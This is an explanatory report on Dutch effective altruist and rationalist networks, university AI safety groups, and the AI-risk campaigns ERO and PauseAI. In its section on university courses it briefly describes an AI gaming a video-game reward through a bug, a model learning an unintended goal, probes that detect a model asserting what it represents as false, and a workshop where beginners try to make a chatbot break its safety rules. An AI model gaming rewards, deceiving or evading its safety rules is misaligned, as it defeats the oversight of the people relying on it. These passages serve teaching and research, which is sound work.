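# Dutch effective altruist and rationalist networks and AI-risk advocacy in the Netherlands

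## What are effective altruism and rationalism, and who campaigns on AI risk in the Netherlands?

Effective altruism and rationalism are two overlapping movements that took shape in Britain and the United States around 2010 and had small Dutch groups by 2013. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, while rationalists try to reason better. Many people in both movements came to believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction when few others took the idea seriously. Two organisations that campaign publicly on that danger began in the Netherlands: the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) in Amsterdam in 2021, and PauseAI in Utrecht in 2023. The campaigns share some people, some funders and a lot of vocabulary with the older networks, but it is harder to establish how much the networks influenced them.

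### The two movements

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. *EA Netherland's theory of change*, published by the national charity EA Netherlands (EAN), cites the philosopher William MacAskill for a first approximation of "good": promoting wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. In practice, a committed member might choose a degree or job for the good it allows, give away a substantial part of their income, or work on an EA project. The usual causes are global poverty, animal suffering, existential risk and the growth of the movement itself. EAN adds that a person can be a "highly-engaged effective altruist" without identifying as one, which makes it hard to establish who belongs to the movement.

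The rationalist community gathers around the forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, where people try to improve their reasoning. It has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes or Spinoza. AI was an early subject. In a notice for a meetup at the programmers' conference PyCon (2012), LessWrong readers described the site as a blog "devoted to improving human rationality and artificial intelligence". The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been writing for years about "friendly AI", AI whose goals would be good for people, and he wanted readers who could think clearly about it.

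The Dutch rationalist and effective altruist groups at first met together. According to *Meetup : Utrecht* (2013), topics at the first Amsterdam meetup ranged from general rationality to Bitcoin and friendly AI. A reader who hoped to come to a later meetup replied that they and a friend were both effective altruists. A few months later, the organisers had a joint page for LessWrong and EA on the events site Meetup. Only Effective Altruism Netherlands now uses that page's address.

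### Why both took up AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

The effective altruist argument for working on such risks starts from the premise that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. If that includes people not yet born, extinction would prevent all the lives that could have followed as well as end the lives of everyone now alive, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. Few people work on the problem, so one more person or one more euro should achieve more there than in a crowded field. AI is a possible cause of extinction because a system more capable than humans, with goals that differ from ours and that nobody can correct, might take control or kill people as a side effect of what it was doing. Rationalists mostly started with the risk from AI, since LessWrong's founder had already made it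 his subject.

When the Dutch EA group held its first meeting on AI, probably in late 2014, the organisers gave a shorter version of the argument. They wrote in Effective Altruism in the Netherlands' *Artificial Intelligence* that a direct extrapolation of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power per chip, would put machines with roughly human processing power within reach of major organisations by 2030. They then asked what would happen once someone used that power more efficiently than the brain does. The group needed the rest of the argument to explain why the resulting system might be dangerous, because the extrapolation only estimates when the hardware would be available.

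People can get off this train at several points. They may give little weight to people who do not yet exist, or think the probability too speculative to act on, or doubt that anyone knows how to reduce it. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the concept itself. The dominant approach in the field, they argue, defines existential risk as the loss of very large quantities of value and not as extinction, and it measures that value by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not hold. (Longtermism is the view that the interests of far-future people should weigh heavily in what we do now.)

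The objection applies less to people who fear being killed by AI, because someone who thinks AI might cause mass death within a few decades needs no theory about future generations to want it stopped. The Dutch campaigners' formal aims are close to this fear. ERO set out to reduce "human extinction risks", and PauseAI's foundation says it exists to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI". A campaigner can therefore reach the effective altruists' conclusion without sharing their philosophy or having any contact with them.

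### Who does what

Three kinds of activity are easy to run together, partly because the same people sometimes do all of them.

Effective Altruism Netherlands (EAN) does community-building for the Dutch effective altruism movement, which means recruiting and supporting members through courses, meetups, retreats and career advice. Sjir Hoeijmakers and Remmelt Ellen registered it as a charity in January 2017. It now runs introductory courses, supports local group organisers and holds a conference, EAGxUtrecht.

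Field-building means increasing the number and skill of people who work on a problem, in this case AI safety. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI, mostly from very capable future systems. Student and researcher groups do most of this field-building in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Groningen, Tilburg and Utrecht. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen runs talks, workshops, hackathons and a version of AI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course with weekly group discussions. Only some of these groups have a visible EA background. In *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*, a report for the University of Amsterdam's newspaper, Stoop (2024) traced the Amsterdam group to PhD students alarmed by the progress of language models and by a public letter of warning, and did not mention effective altruism.

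Public advocacy means trying to change public opinion or policy through media work, petitions, lobbying or protest. ERO, a nonprofit founded by the physicist and energy engineer Otto Barten, tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate, at first mainly through opinion articles in Dutch newspapers. PauseAI, founded by Joep Meindertsma, campaigns for an international pause on developing the most powerful AI systems until their makers can show they are safe. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now has chapters in many countries.

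These categories overlap. EAN organises AI safety retreats, which are field-building, and ERO does research as well as media work. But the distinction matters for any claim about influence. A student who finishes a reading course in Delft may go on to work in a laboratory or a ministry, join a protest, or return to an ordinary degree, and only joining a protest adds to public campaigning.

Bits of Freedom, the leading Dutch digital-rights organisation, does research, campaigns and lobbies, much as the AI-risk advocates do, but it is trying to protect different things. Its *Bits of who?* (2019) names two basic rights, privacy and freedom of communication, and its *What we do* places them within a wider aim of keeping technological power in check through democracy and the rule of law. A digital-rights group looks first at what companies or states are doing to people with technology now, whereas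 AI safety groups look first at what future systems might do if nobody could control them. Both may want binding law. In Bits of Freedom's *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026), the policy adviser Nadia Benaissa complained that the EU had delayed its AI Act and exempted military use from it, and she answered the AI companies' extinction warnings by saying that AI already kills people in war. The ZZD-coalitie, another Dutch campaign of 2026, objects to the influence of narrow interests on government AI policy and to a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam. Neither group does community-building for effective altruism or field-building for AI safety, in the senses used here.

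### A short timeline

- November 2013: seven people attended a LessWrong meetup in a Starbucks beside Amsterdam's main station, by the count in *Meetup : Amsterdam* (2013).
- March 2014: nine people met in Utrecht to discuss effective altruism, at what the organisers described in *Meetup : Utrecht* (2014) as "not purely a LessWrong meetup". By the next meeting, on an essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, they had the joint Meetup page, which they announced in another *Meetup : Utrecht* (2014).
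- May 2017: EAN held its launch event, with a talk by Singer. One session there, Ellen and Hoeijmakers wrote, found volunteers for an online AI safety course.
- May 2021: Barten founded ERO.
- 2022: people interested in AI safety set up a national WhatsApp community at a retreat.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founded PauseAI.
- September 2023: PhD students founded the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam.
- November 2023: two organisers announced a national coordination forum for the university groups, ERO and PauseAI. The same month PauseAI protested at the first AI Safety Summit, in England.
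- February 2024: PauseAI gained a Dutch legal entity, Stichting PauseAI.
- May 2024: PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries.
- November 2024: the American magazine TIME published Barten's proposal for a treaty on AI safety, which TIME's *Otto Barten* lists.
- September 2025: readers of Astral Codex Ten were still meeting in an Amsterdam park, at the invitation of Tom (2025), in *Amsterdam*.
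- April 2026: the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, was PauseAI's largest single funder, as Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported for Fortune.

The campaigns may have grown out of the networks, but the order of events is equally consistent with two founders starting them because of what they read in the news.

### What counts as a link

Three things can pass from a network to a campaign: people, money and ideas. Each leaves different traces.

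Board and staff lists are the best evidence of personal links. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists Barten as secretary of PauseAI's foundation, which firmly connects the two campaigns but does not connect either to effective altruism. There is better evidence of a link to rationalism in the case of Pierre Vandenberghe. The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) listed him in its first team as a marketer who enjoyed writing about rationality, effective altruism and existential risk, and an organiser of the national meetup group *Rationality* has the same name. They are almost certainly the same person, so someone with rationalist interests worked at ERO in its first year. However, the meetup group's listed events date from 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear whether he came to ERO through Dutch rationalists or found them later.

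Shared events are weaker evidence. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023) described the university groups, ERO and PauseAI as "EA-adjacent", and the forum brought one or two representatives of each to its meetings. This is good evidence that these people knew one another by the end of 2023. But earlier contact had been "largely sporadic and informal", and after the second meeting the organisers found that members had no capacity for joint working groups and expected only to share information. Both campaigns already existed by then, so the forum cannot explain how they began.

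The best evidence of funding is a grant record, which lists the giver, the amount, the date and usually the purpose, followed by a founder's statement. Barten has said that ERO's past supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported EA fund. He called the sums "relatively modest". ERO was self-funded when it started and announced its first grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund only in 2022. A grant received after an organisation's founding may keep it running, but it does not show why somebody started it. A foreign grant also does not show that Dutch networks were involved.

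Influence through ideas is the hardest kind to trace, because people pick up ideas everywhere. The strong evidence is a campaigner who names a source, or a borrowing too specific to be chance. PauseAI's name is a fair example, since Goldman traces it to a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in AI development. Agreement alone proves very little. In August 2026 the campaigning organisation WeMove Europe asked the EU to lead the way to a temporary pause on dangerous AI until companies could prove to independent inspectors that their systems were safe, which is close to PauseAI's own demand. Yet WeMove Europe's *AI voor mensen, niet voor techmiljardairs!* (2026) ("AI for people, not for tech billionaires!") is based on recent incidents of AI systems out of control and on anger at the companies' owners, and does not mention effective altruism. The two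 groups may be connected behind the scenes, but the resemblance is no evidence of this when both could have read the same newspapers. It would have been better evidence in 2013, when there were few places a Dutch person could have picked up a worry about friendly AI.

A founder's own account is often the only evidence of motive, and it may be shaped by its audience. In *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory*, posted on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Otto (2021) claimed "significant overlap with Effective Altruism" for a new foundation that wanted the movement's cooperation and was open to outside funding. PauseAI tells the general public that one man put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger. Both accounts may be true, but each is also what its audience would most like to hear. Newspapers that repeat such accounts do not always confirm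 them independently. Goldman's sentence on PauseAI's growth into "a global grassroots movement", for example, matches the organisation's own wording.

Self-reported figures need similar care, even when they are accurate. The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) aimed to raise the number of articles on existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by 25%, and reported a rise of 29% for 2021. It disclosed that it had counted seven articles on existential risk and AI in the national print media that appeared without its help, and had placed two more, which is 29% of seven. One article would have missed the target, so the percentage adds very little to the fact that ERO placed two opinion pieces. ERO also gave a reach of 1.2 million, but this is the combined readership that the two newspapers claim, and nobody knows how many of those readers read the pieces.

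EAN has also been frank about its numbers. Its theory of change answers the question of how monitoring is going with "Not well enough". *Updates from the Dutch EA community* reported very fast growth in 2022 and apologised for an "overly braggadocious tone", which it attributed to ChatGPT's help in writing parts of it.

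## How did Dutch effective altruist and rationalist groups grow?

A LessWrong meetup in Amsterdam drew seven people, almost certainly on 23 November 2013. One of them thought seven was "not bad for so small a country". *Meetup : Amsterdam* gives the date only as "Saturday the 23rd", but the people who came agreed to meet again in December, and 2013 is the only year between LessWrong's launch in 2009 and the Utrecht meetings of 2014 in which 23 November was a Saturday.

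Almost all the growth was among effective altruists, and it was fastest in 2022, when EAN first had paid staff. Dutch rationalists were still meeting in a park in 2025. By then EAN had about 750 active members, and 517 people came to its conference in Amsterdam, according to its co-directors, Herbert and mariekedev (2026), in *EA Netherlands*.

### The LessWrong meetups

Much of the agenda at the LessWrong meetups was soon about effective altruism. When the organisers announced the Utrecht meeting of 5 April 2014 in *Utrecht* (2014), they had no topic and asked readers for suggestions. Imma Six offered to introduce a discussion of ethical career choice, and asked people to look first at the website of 80,000 Hours, a British organisation that advises on careers that do good.

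The joint Meetup page's address now ends in "lweanl", which looks like an abbreviation of LessWrong, effective altruism and Netherlands, though nothing on the page explains it. In April 2014 the address mentioned only LessWrong, so the page probably began as a LessWrong page and added effective altruism within a few months. The rationalists later left, and Effective Altruism Netherlands now describes the page as a place for EA organisers around the country to post events.

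The separation had happened by 2017. That year Ellen and Hoeijmakers listed "the LessWrong Amsterdam community" among several outside groups that EAN had explored working with. None of these approaches led to a significant collaboration.

In July 2022, Tekofsky (2022, *July Meet Up*) invited rationalists from across the country to a park in Utrecht to begin an attempt "to revive the scene in NL". Her online chat server had gained over 30 members in two weeks, but only three people registered on the event's page, one of them as a maybe. The resulting group, Rationality - NL, aimed for one event a month. It lists nine between July 2022 and February 2024, including a winter solstice celebration in Amsterdam and a discussion evening in Zwolle, and none since. The organisers say the list omits some events, including meetups for readers of Astral Codex Ten, so the lack of later listings does not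 prove that the revival failed.

Those meetups continued. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) lists more than 180 cities, including two in the Netherlands, Amsterdam (3 May) and Eindhoven (9 May). Utrecht, which hosted the combined meetings of 2014 and the revival of 2022, is not listed. Germany has fourteen cities on the list, and Switzerland, with about half the Dutch population, has four. If Dutch campaigning on AI was unusual, a large rationalist scene is unlikely to be the reason.

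### A charity without salaries

Kellie Liket and Robert Boogaard of Effective Giving, a network of foundations and wealthy donors, helped Hoeijmakers and Ellen register EAN in 2017. In *Testing an EA network-building strategy in the Netherlands*, Ellen (2017) wrote that the new charity had a board of three and two full-time employees, himself and Hoeijmakers, and that they were still raising the money for their salaries.

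The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a British charity that supports EA groups worldwide, rejected their application for funding later that year. Its staff worried that a new national organisation might spread a diluted version of the ideas, and were unsure that the two founders were as capable as someone CEA would hire itself. This account comes from the founders, and there is little reason to doubt it because it hardly flatters them.

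EAN changed its strategy twice in its first ten months. It began by finding volunteers for projects. After its launch event in May, for which 139 people registered, it tried to build specialised networks by profession and cause. One of the first three was RAISE, Toon Alfrink's online AI safety course, which had found volunteers at the launch. AI was therefore part of EAN's work from the first year. By October the founders had concluded that the Dutch community lacked the committed and skilled people to fill these networks, and they turned to lectures and events. Their database listed 234 people. Some local groups were barely active. A commenter on Ellen's strategy noted that the last event in Leiden had drawn two people, and Ellen mentioned that the organiser there was about to return to Germany.

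EAN remained a volunteer group for several years. In *EA Netherlands is hiring a Co-Director (not a joke)*, an advertisement for Marieke de Visscher's successor, her colleague credits her with a large part in turning EAN into a nonprofit with staff. At the end of 2021 the Netherlands had one university group, PISE in Rotterdam, and 45 people had completed an introductory EA course that year. When Barten founded ERO in May 2021, there was hardly an organised Dutch movement for a campaign to recruit from, though he may well have known individual effective altruists.

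### Ten university groups in six months

In February 2022 EAN hired two full-time community builders, who set out to start a group at every Dutch university. They modelled the groups on PISE, where in two years more than a hundred students had completed a course. EAN describes the method, which was simple enough to repeat quickly, in *How to kick start 10 university groups in 6 months*.

EAN first looked for one or two founders at each university who already knew the ideas well enough to lead a discussion. Most of the twenty it found already had some connection to the movement. Five came from the staff's personal EA networks and five through international contacts such as 80,000 Hours. Three had taken a national course, three responded to outreach on social media, and four approached EAN themselves.

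The founders then opened a WhatsApp group, held an introductory event and ran a four-week discussion course. EAN gave each group €750, fortnightly calls with the other founders and individual advice. After a few months it handed each group over to a CEA programme that provided a mentor, a stipend and a plan for the first semester. The groups recruited mostly through posters, QR codes and friends. In Eindhoven the organisers set up a table on campus and gave away dozens of books on different causes, partly because offering a wide choice felt less like "handing out bibles".

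Groups were easy to staff because serving on the board or committee of a Dutch student association carries some status. Students would help organise events even without much interest in the ideas behind them. About a third of PISE's committee members in its first year had never taken the course or anything like it. This became a problem as newcomers soon outnumbered the people who knew what effective altruism was, and the next board made the course compulsory.

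The organisers cut much of the material on longtermism to fit the shorter course into four weeks, and they thought this might explain how much interest in longtermism their students showed. Hundreds of students therefore took an introduction that spent little time on the argument about extinction. Members in Utrecht, Delft and Eindhoven still started AI safety groups within about a year. The Utrecht group attracted many master's students in AI, who had their own reasons to be interested.

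EAN reported that in 2022 the number of university groups grew from 1 to 13 and the number of city groups from 1 to 3. Course completions rose from 45 to about 400, about 350 of them through EAN and the local groups and the rest through CEA's online programme. EAN itself taught only about 60 of these people, so student volunteers did most of the teaching. Students from PISE also started EAGxRotterdam, a conference that drew over 650 people. Its visitors were more willing to recommend it than visitors to any other European EA conference were to recommend theirs, according to CEA's records, which go back to 2018.

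Completing a course is a modest achievement and doesn't show that a participant became an effective altruist. In Rotterdam, it meant attending more than 80% of the sessions of a five-week course. When the groups were founded is easier to confirm from sources other than EAN's own reports. For example, Effective Altruism Eindhoven's *Our Mission* also dates that group to 2022, and names CEA and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as its funders.

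One reader took EAN's account as a declaration of victory and asked for predictions instead. He had seen organisers come to his own city and start a group that was gone a semester later. The author publicly forecast a 75% chance that at least seven of the new groups would still be active in 2024.

### Bregman and the newspapers

The groups expanded while Rutger Bregman, a bestselling Dutch historian, was taking an interest in effective altruism. By the spring of 2023 he had published several articles on it and discussed it on podcasts. EAN considered his support extremely valuable and showed that attention to its LinkedIn page jumped after he linked to it. A student in Utrecht who was new to organising sent him a private message asking for an event. He agreed, and the student groups sold out a lecture hall for about 500 people. At another event, about 375 people came to hear him debate effective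 altruism with two professors.

EAN has never published a count of people who joined because of Bregman. It did not recruit him, and its co-director James Herbert wrote that Bregman had mostly followed his own curiosity. The new groups were lucky in their timing, since a year earlier a student who liked his articles would have had almost no group to join.

Bregman's later influence on EAN was less direct. He became critical of effective altruism and proposed "moral ambition" as an alternative, with a School for Moral Ambition that helps people move into more useful careers. Commenters under *Effective altruism is stumbling* on the EA Forum thought his criticisms were weak, though one liked the project because its principles were so close to those of effective altruism.

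Bregman, the best-known Dutch sympathiser of effective altruism, helped push EA Netherlands (EAN) towards AI by building the School. EAN had been trying to help career switchers itself, without much success. Once the School began to take shape, EAN left them to Bregman and put its resources into supporting researchers and practitioners, including through AI safety retreats. *EA Netherlands' Annual Strategy for 2024* (2024) adds a financial reason. The School would take on subjects such as alternative protein and tobacco regulation, which EAN's closest funders were not prioritising, and this freed EAN to concentrate on global catastrophic risks.

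Dutch newspapers and magazines wrote a good deal about the movement in these years. EAN listed a cover story in a major weekly, a twelve-page feature in one newspaper's weekend supplement and a four-page feature in another's. It also listed critical articles in *Jacobin Nederland*, *Vrij Nederland* and the newspaper *NRC*, and its board published a reply to the one in *NRC*.

Some Dutch criticism of effective altruism predates the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried. Daemen (2022), *Wees gewaarschuwd voor al te effectieve altruïsten* ("Be warned about all too effective altruists"), appeared on 4 October. After the collapse, Le Grand and Roberts (2022), writing from London, observed that the quality press criticised effective altruism when one might have expected it to criticise cryptocurrencies.

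A year later, *EA Netherlands' Annual Strategy for 2024* listed hostile accounts of the movement as one of EAN's four main problems. These accounts circulated mostly in English-speaking countries, but EAN saw early signs that they were reaching the Netherlands and making it harder to work with policy specialists, researchers and cultural institutions. The strategy does not name FTX or give an example of a partner who withdrew.

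### Did the growth of 2022 last?

The new groups mostly lasted, but the pace of recruitment did not. EAN has published these approximate figures for people in the Netherlands who completed an introductory course:

| Year | All courses | EAN's own course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 45 | not given |
| 2022 | 400 | 60 |
| 2023 | 300 | 60 |
| 2024 | 200 | 36 |
| 2025 | 250 | 87 |

The totals are rough, and EAN may not have counted CEA's online programme the same way each year. Still, the number halved in two years, to a low that was more than four times the 2021 total, and then recovered a little.

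The FTX scandal may have contributed to the decline, since the timing fits, but it probably did more damage among the policy specialists and academics whom EAN worried about than among first-year students. It could put off only people who had heard of effective altruism, and early results from a national survey that EAN commissioned from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, suggested that just 0.5 to 1.5% of the Dutch population really knew of it.

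Groups may also have run out of founders' friends to invite. Every new group in 2022 had found that asking friends and fellow students was the best way to fill a course. This does not explain the 2024 drop in EAN's own course, which EAN attributed to reaching too few people. EAN hired two marketing agencies, and by mid-2025 well over half of its applicants came from Instagram, up from almost none at the start of 2024. Completions more than doubled, but participants became less enthusiastic as the course grew. Its net promoter score, the percentage who would warmly recommend it minus the percentage who would not, fell from 62 in 2024 to 38 in January 2026.

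Herbert and mariekedev reported about 16 active local groups in 2025, the same number as in 2022, when there were 13 university groups and three city groups, and most of the university groups had managed to hand over to a new board. The 16 groups in 2025 may not be the same ones as in 2022.

The size of the community has hardly changed either. EAN estimated about 700 effective altruists in the Netherlands at the end of 2023 and about 750 active members two years later, of whom roughly 300 were new. If the two estimates measure the same thing, at least 250 of the original 700 were no longer active. EAN seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Its plan for 2026, under the motto "build the room before we fill it", is to offer more in-person events to people who have finished the course.

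Conference attendance is a weaker measure of the Dutch community because many visitors come from abroad. Attendance fell from over 650 in Rotterdam in 2022 to 380 in Utrecht in 2024, then rose to 517 in Amsterdam in 2025.

The Dutch movement is nevertheless large by international standards. In a worldwide survey of effective altruists, 5.8% of respondents lived in the Netherlands, the fourth-largest share of any country, and no city outside Britain and the United States had more respondents than Amsterdam. People choose whether to answer such surveys, so pledges to donate may be a better measure. In 2025 the Netherlands had 4.8 new Giving What We Can pledges per million inhabitants, compared with 3.9 in Britain, 1.7 in the United States and 1.6 in Germany. The Dutch figure represents only 85 people, 52 of whom took a trial pledge, and a busy booth at the Amsterdam conference may have increased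 it.

### How much of EAN's work is about AI?

EAN does not publish a percentage, and nobody else can calculate one from its accounts. It spent about €197,000 in its latest grant period, excluding the conference, and €135,000 of that paid two part-time co-directors who work on everything.

Judging by its calendar, EAN seems to have devoted a fairly small share of its activities to AI safety. In 2025 it organised three co-working days on the subject, with 44 attendances in total, and only 9% of attendees were new to effective altruism. Herbert and mariekedev concluded that the days had improved coordination among people already in the field but had failed as outreach.

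AI is much more prominent in what people did afterwards. EAN commissioned Bath Social & Development Research to interview 24 people who had taken part in its activities over the previous three to four years. The interviewers did not know which organisation they were evaluating and did not ask about particular programmes, which made people less likely to credit EAN out of politeness. Eighteen of the 24 connected EAN to a concrete change in their career or education, and the report noted a strong movement into AI safety. That is a high share, but everyone in the sample had engaged with EAN, and nobody knows how many would have gone into AI safety without it.

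EAN also published six anonymous member stories, chosen to show a range of outcomes. Three of the six members went into AI safety, though none took up public campaigning. One became a researcher who evaluates language models, one found a policy research job at a European organisation, and one now helps run a local AI safety group.

The third of these people had started at a rationality workshop. EAN ran six such workshops in 2025, attended by 76 different people. That is more than ten times the attendance at the first Amsterdam meetup and more than double the membership Tekofsky announced for her chat server in 2022. Ordinary effective altruist evenings are no bigger than rationalist ones. Recent events on EAN's Meetup page had between 5 and 13 people signed up. But the effective altruists have about sixteen groups holding such evenings, as well as an office in Amsterdam and paid staff.

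## What do the university AI safety groups do, and what has come of them?

The AI safety groups at Dutch universities mainly teach. Students recruit other students, take them through a reading course and then try to find them something useful to do next. The groups filled their courses easily, and by November 2023 those in five cities had counted 162 course completions. Finding work for the people who finish has been much harder, because volunteers run the groups and jobs in the field are scarce. Organisers have tried several times to set up a national body that could help. Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN), which grew out of the student group in Groningen and became a national foundation in 2026, has achieved the most so far.

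### How a group works

Recruitment usually starts with a free event with no commitment. At SAIN Utrecht's *AI Safety Workshop* in September 2026, the organisers planned to have beginners try to make a chatbot break its safety rules, then explain why the tricks worked and tell people about their courses. Another event in the city drew 62 people, when AI Safety Utrecht (AISU) opened a reading course with a talk by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, a research fellow at the AI company Anthropic.

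People who want more can apply for a course. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) selects applicants for commitment and for a mix of perspectives. AISIG's *Courses* describes a weekly schedule of two to four hours of reading at home, followed by a two-hour discussion or tutorial led by a facilitator. Towards the end, participants do their own project, get feedback from the facilitators, and meet people who work in the field. Those who complete the course get a certificate from AISIG, without the university's involvement.

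AI Safety Amsterdam uses a curriculum by BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit that trains people for work on AI safety, and supplies only the facilitators. It invites people to register as participants or facilitators, which suggests that facilitators need not be experts. A handful of students can therefore offer a serious course within months of deciding to start a group.

The AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF) course has changed over the years, but *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an outline from the American student group MIT AI Alignment, gives a good idea of its contents. The course it describes lasts eight weeks. Participants start with how neural networks learn, then look at how fast AI is improving and where that might lead. Next comes "outer alignment", the problem of giving a system a goal that matches what its designers want. Jan Wehner, a founder of the Delft group, gave his university's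 newspaper a standard example: developers reward an AI for a high score in a video game, and it finds a bug that produces points without playing the game properly. "Inner alignment" is the further problem that a system may learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The remaining sessions cover ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, technical methods of preventing one, and policy.

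Many participants do not do the reading. *AI safety university organizing*, a collection of lessons from people who run such groups, gives this as one reason for handing out printed texts and letting everyone read during the session. The MIT group assigns no work outside its meetings, while the Groningen group kept the homework. A certificate may therefore represent different amounts of study in different places, even where the curriculum is the same.

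After the course, many groups offer a hackathon, a short competition in which teams build something and may win prize money. At one of the first in Delft, participants devised tests for whether an AI system is safe enough to release, then tried to make them work. Apart Research, which organises AI safety hackathons internationally, supplied the format for several Dutch groups. The Delft group also met every week to go through one topic in depth. AISIG's *Research & Discussion Groups* met every two weeks in cafés and offices in Groningen, with doctoral researchers and professionals as mentors.

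Some of this work is technical. One session of SAIN Utrecht's *AI Safety Technical Course* was on linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to find out what information it holds. A probe may reveal, for example, that a model has just asserted a statement it represents as false. To earn a certificate, participants had to attend in person and complete programming exercises. Eighteen people signed up for the session on probes. Fourteen signed up for *AI Safety Technical Course 3* and sixteen for *AI Safety Technical Course 4*, which both covered ways of training models by reward.

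None of these activities is campaigning, though the closest is the blog that the Groningen group, AISIG, introduced in *Practicing Public Outreach*. The group wanted to publish weekly posts, on subjects from bias to extinction, that nearly everyone could follow with some effort. It aimed to inform readers and did not ask them to support a law or a pause.

### Which groups came out of effective altruism?

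The overlap between effective altruist and AI safety groups is clearest in Eindhoven and Tilburg, where the same person founded both. Donders, a biomedical engineering graduate who later took a master's in the philosophy of data, lists all four groups on his EA Forum profile. The Eindhoven AI Safety Team and the Tilburg AI Safety Initiative both wrote that AI might prove "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity", though Tilburg added that it concentrated on governance, the rules and institutions that control AI.

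According to EAN's account of its 2022 expansion, members of the new effective altruist groups in Delft and Utrecht went on to start AI safety groups. The Delft AI Safety Initiative also had an entry on the EA Forum. Its organisers did not stress the connection outside the movement, at least in print. In *Humans of TU Delft*, Wehner told the university newspaper, Delta, that he and four fellow students had found each other through "our mutual interest in this area". The article does not mention effective altruism. The two accounts are compatible, since students can meet through an effective altruist group and still see AI as their common interest.

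The Delft group's starting date supports EAN's version. Delta published the interview about a week after the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, when the group was about four months old. The group must have started around the end of 2022, a few months after EAN's push, so the letter cannot have been the reason, though it may have helped with recruitment later. By the time of the interview, the group had 20 to 30 active people, had held two hackathons and was teaching its reading course for the second time.

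Organisers had good reason to start a separate group for AI safety. *AI safety university groups*, an EA Forum post that encouraged them to do so, reported that an AI safety reading group could attract dozens of people, many of whom general effective altruist recruitment would have missed. A computer science student with no interest in global health or animal welfare may still want to know whether the systems they are learning to build are dangerous. Organisers would reach more people this way, but the new members would have weaker ties to the movement. Someone could finish the Delft course without becoming an effective altruist, and perhaps without knowing that effective altruists had started the group.

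Groningen's organisers moved further from the movement's usual approach. AISIG's mission statement covers "the full spectrum of existing and potential harms from AI", including social inequality. In the 2024–2025 academic year the group replaced AISF with *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, a course by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety. AISF had concentrated on whether people could keep control of advanced systems. The new course also covered deliberate misuse, accidents and people's growing dependence on AI. The group split students into a technical cohort and a governance cohort because many of them had a legal background.

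### Amsterdam

The AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam (AISA) had to win over its university. Co-founder Leonard Bereska, a doctoral student in AI, told Stoop on the group's first anniversary that open academic debate about systems more intelligent than people had been unheard of there. He described a science campus with strong competition and an emphasis on making AI more capable. He thought AI systems that could do devastating and irreversible damage might well exist by 2027.

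The university's AI courses did not cover AI safety, so students had little chance of becoming interested in it there. Bereska asked lecturers one by one to include it, and several agreed. He did not know whether anyone had tried this before, since lecturers and committees normally decide the curriculum among themselves. The group then grew within a year from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral students. Bereska had expected researchers to be interested and was surprised that students were the most concerned.

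This may be the most important thing any of the groups has done. A lecture in an ordinary degree reaches everyone enrolled, not just the people who would choose to take a reading course. It also continues after the organisers graduate, provided the lecturer keeps it. However, Bereska did not say how many courses had changed or how much time they gave to the subject, which could be anything from a few slides to several weeks.

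The Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative was in touch with people close to effective altruism early on, though its founders may not have come from the movement. In 2023 it invited Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, to give the keynote at a panel discussion. Open Philanthropy also funded effective altruist groups. ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, sponsored the evening. After Cotra's talk, a doctoral student who had spoken publicly about existential risk and three faculty members, who worked on probabilistic modelling, human vision and generative models, discussed which dangers worried them most. The organisers evidently had to look outside AI safety to fill the panel. This is reasonable for a new subject, but the lack of specialists leaves students with few people to supervise them.

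Bereska hoped to start a mentoring programme pairing students with experienced researchers. In 2026, AI Safety Amsterdam was still advertising for researchers willing to supervise students. It also ran courses, hackathons and talks, and had a small group that studied the inner workings of AI models.

### What do the 162 completions show?

The only national count comes from the Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum of 2023. HenningB and Herbert, who organised it, asked the groups for their attendance figures and published them on the EA Forum that November:

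| City | Completed the reading course | Attended hackathons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

There was clearly demand for the course in more than one city. Five groups of volunteers, most without a professor's backing, each persuaded about 20 to 50 people to finish it, though it earned no credits. Hackathons were mostly a Delft activity. Delft accounts for 55 of the 74 attendances, and the other four cities together account for 19, possibly including people who came more than once. Delft has a technical university and keen organisers, which make it a good place for a programming contest, so its turnout isn't evidence that course graduates generally went on to practical work.

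Adding the two totals would not give the number of people involved, because someone who took the course in Delft and went to both early hackathons there might be counted three times. The organisers also did not say when the count began or how many people started the course, so the completion rate is unknown. Amsterdam's count of 20 is a little odd if the group began in September 2023, because a course of about eight weeks would barely have finished by the time the figures came out. Somebody was probably teaching it there before the group officially existed.

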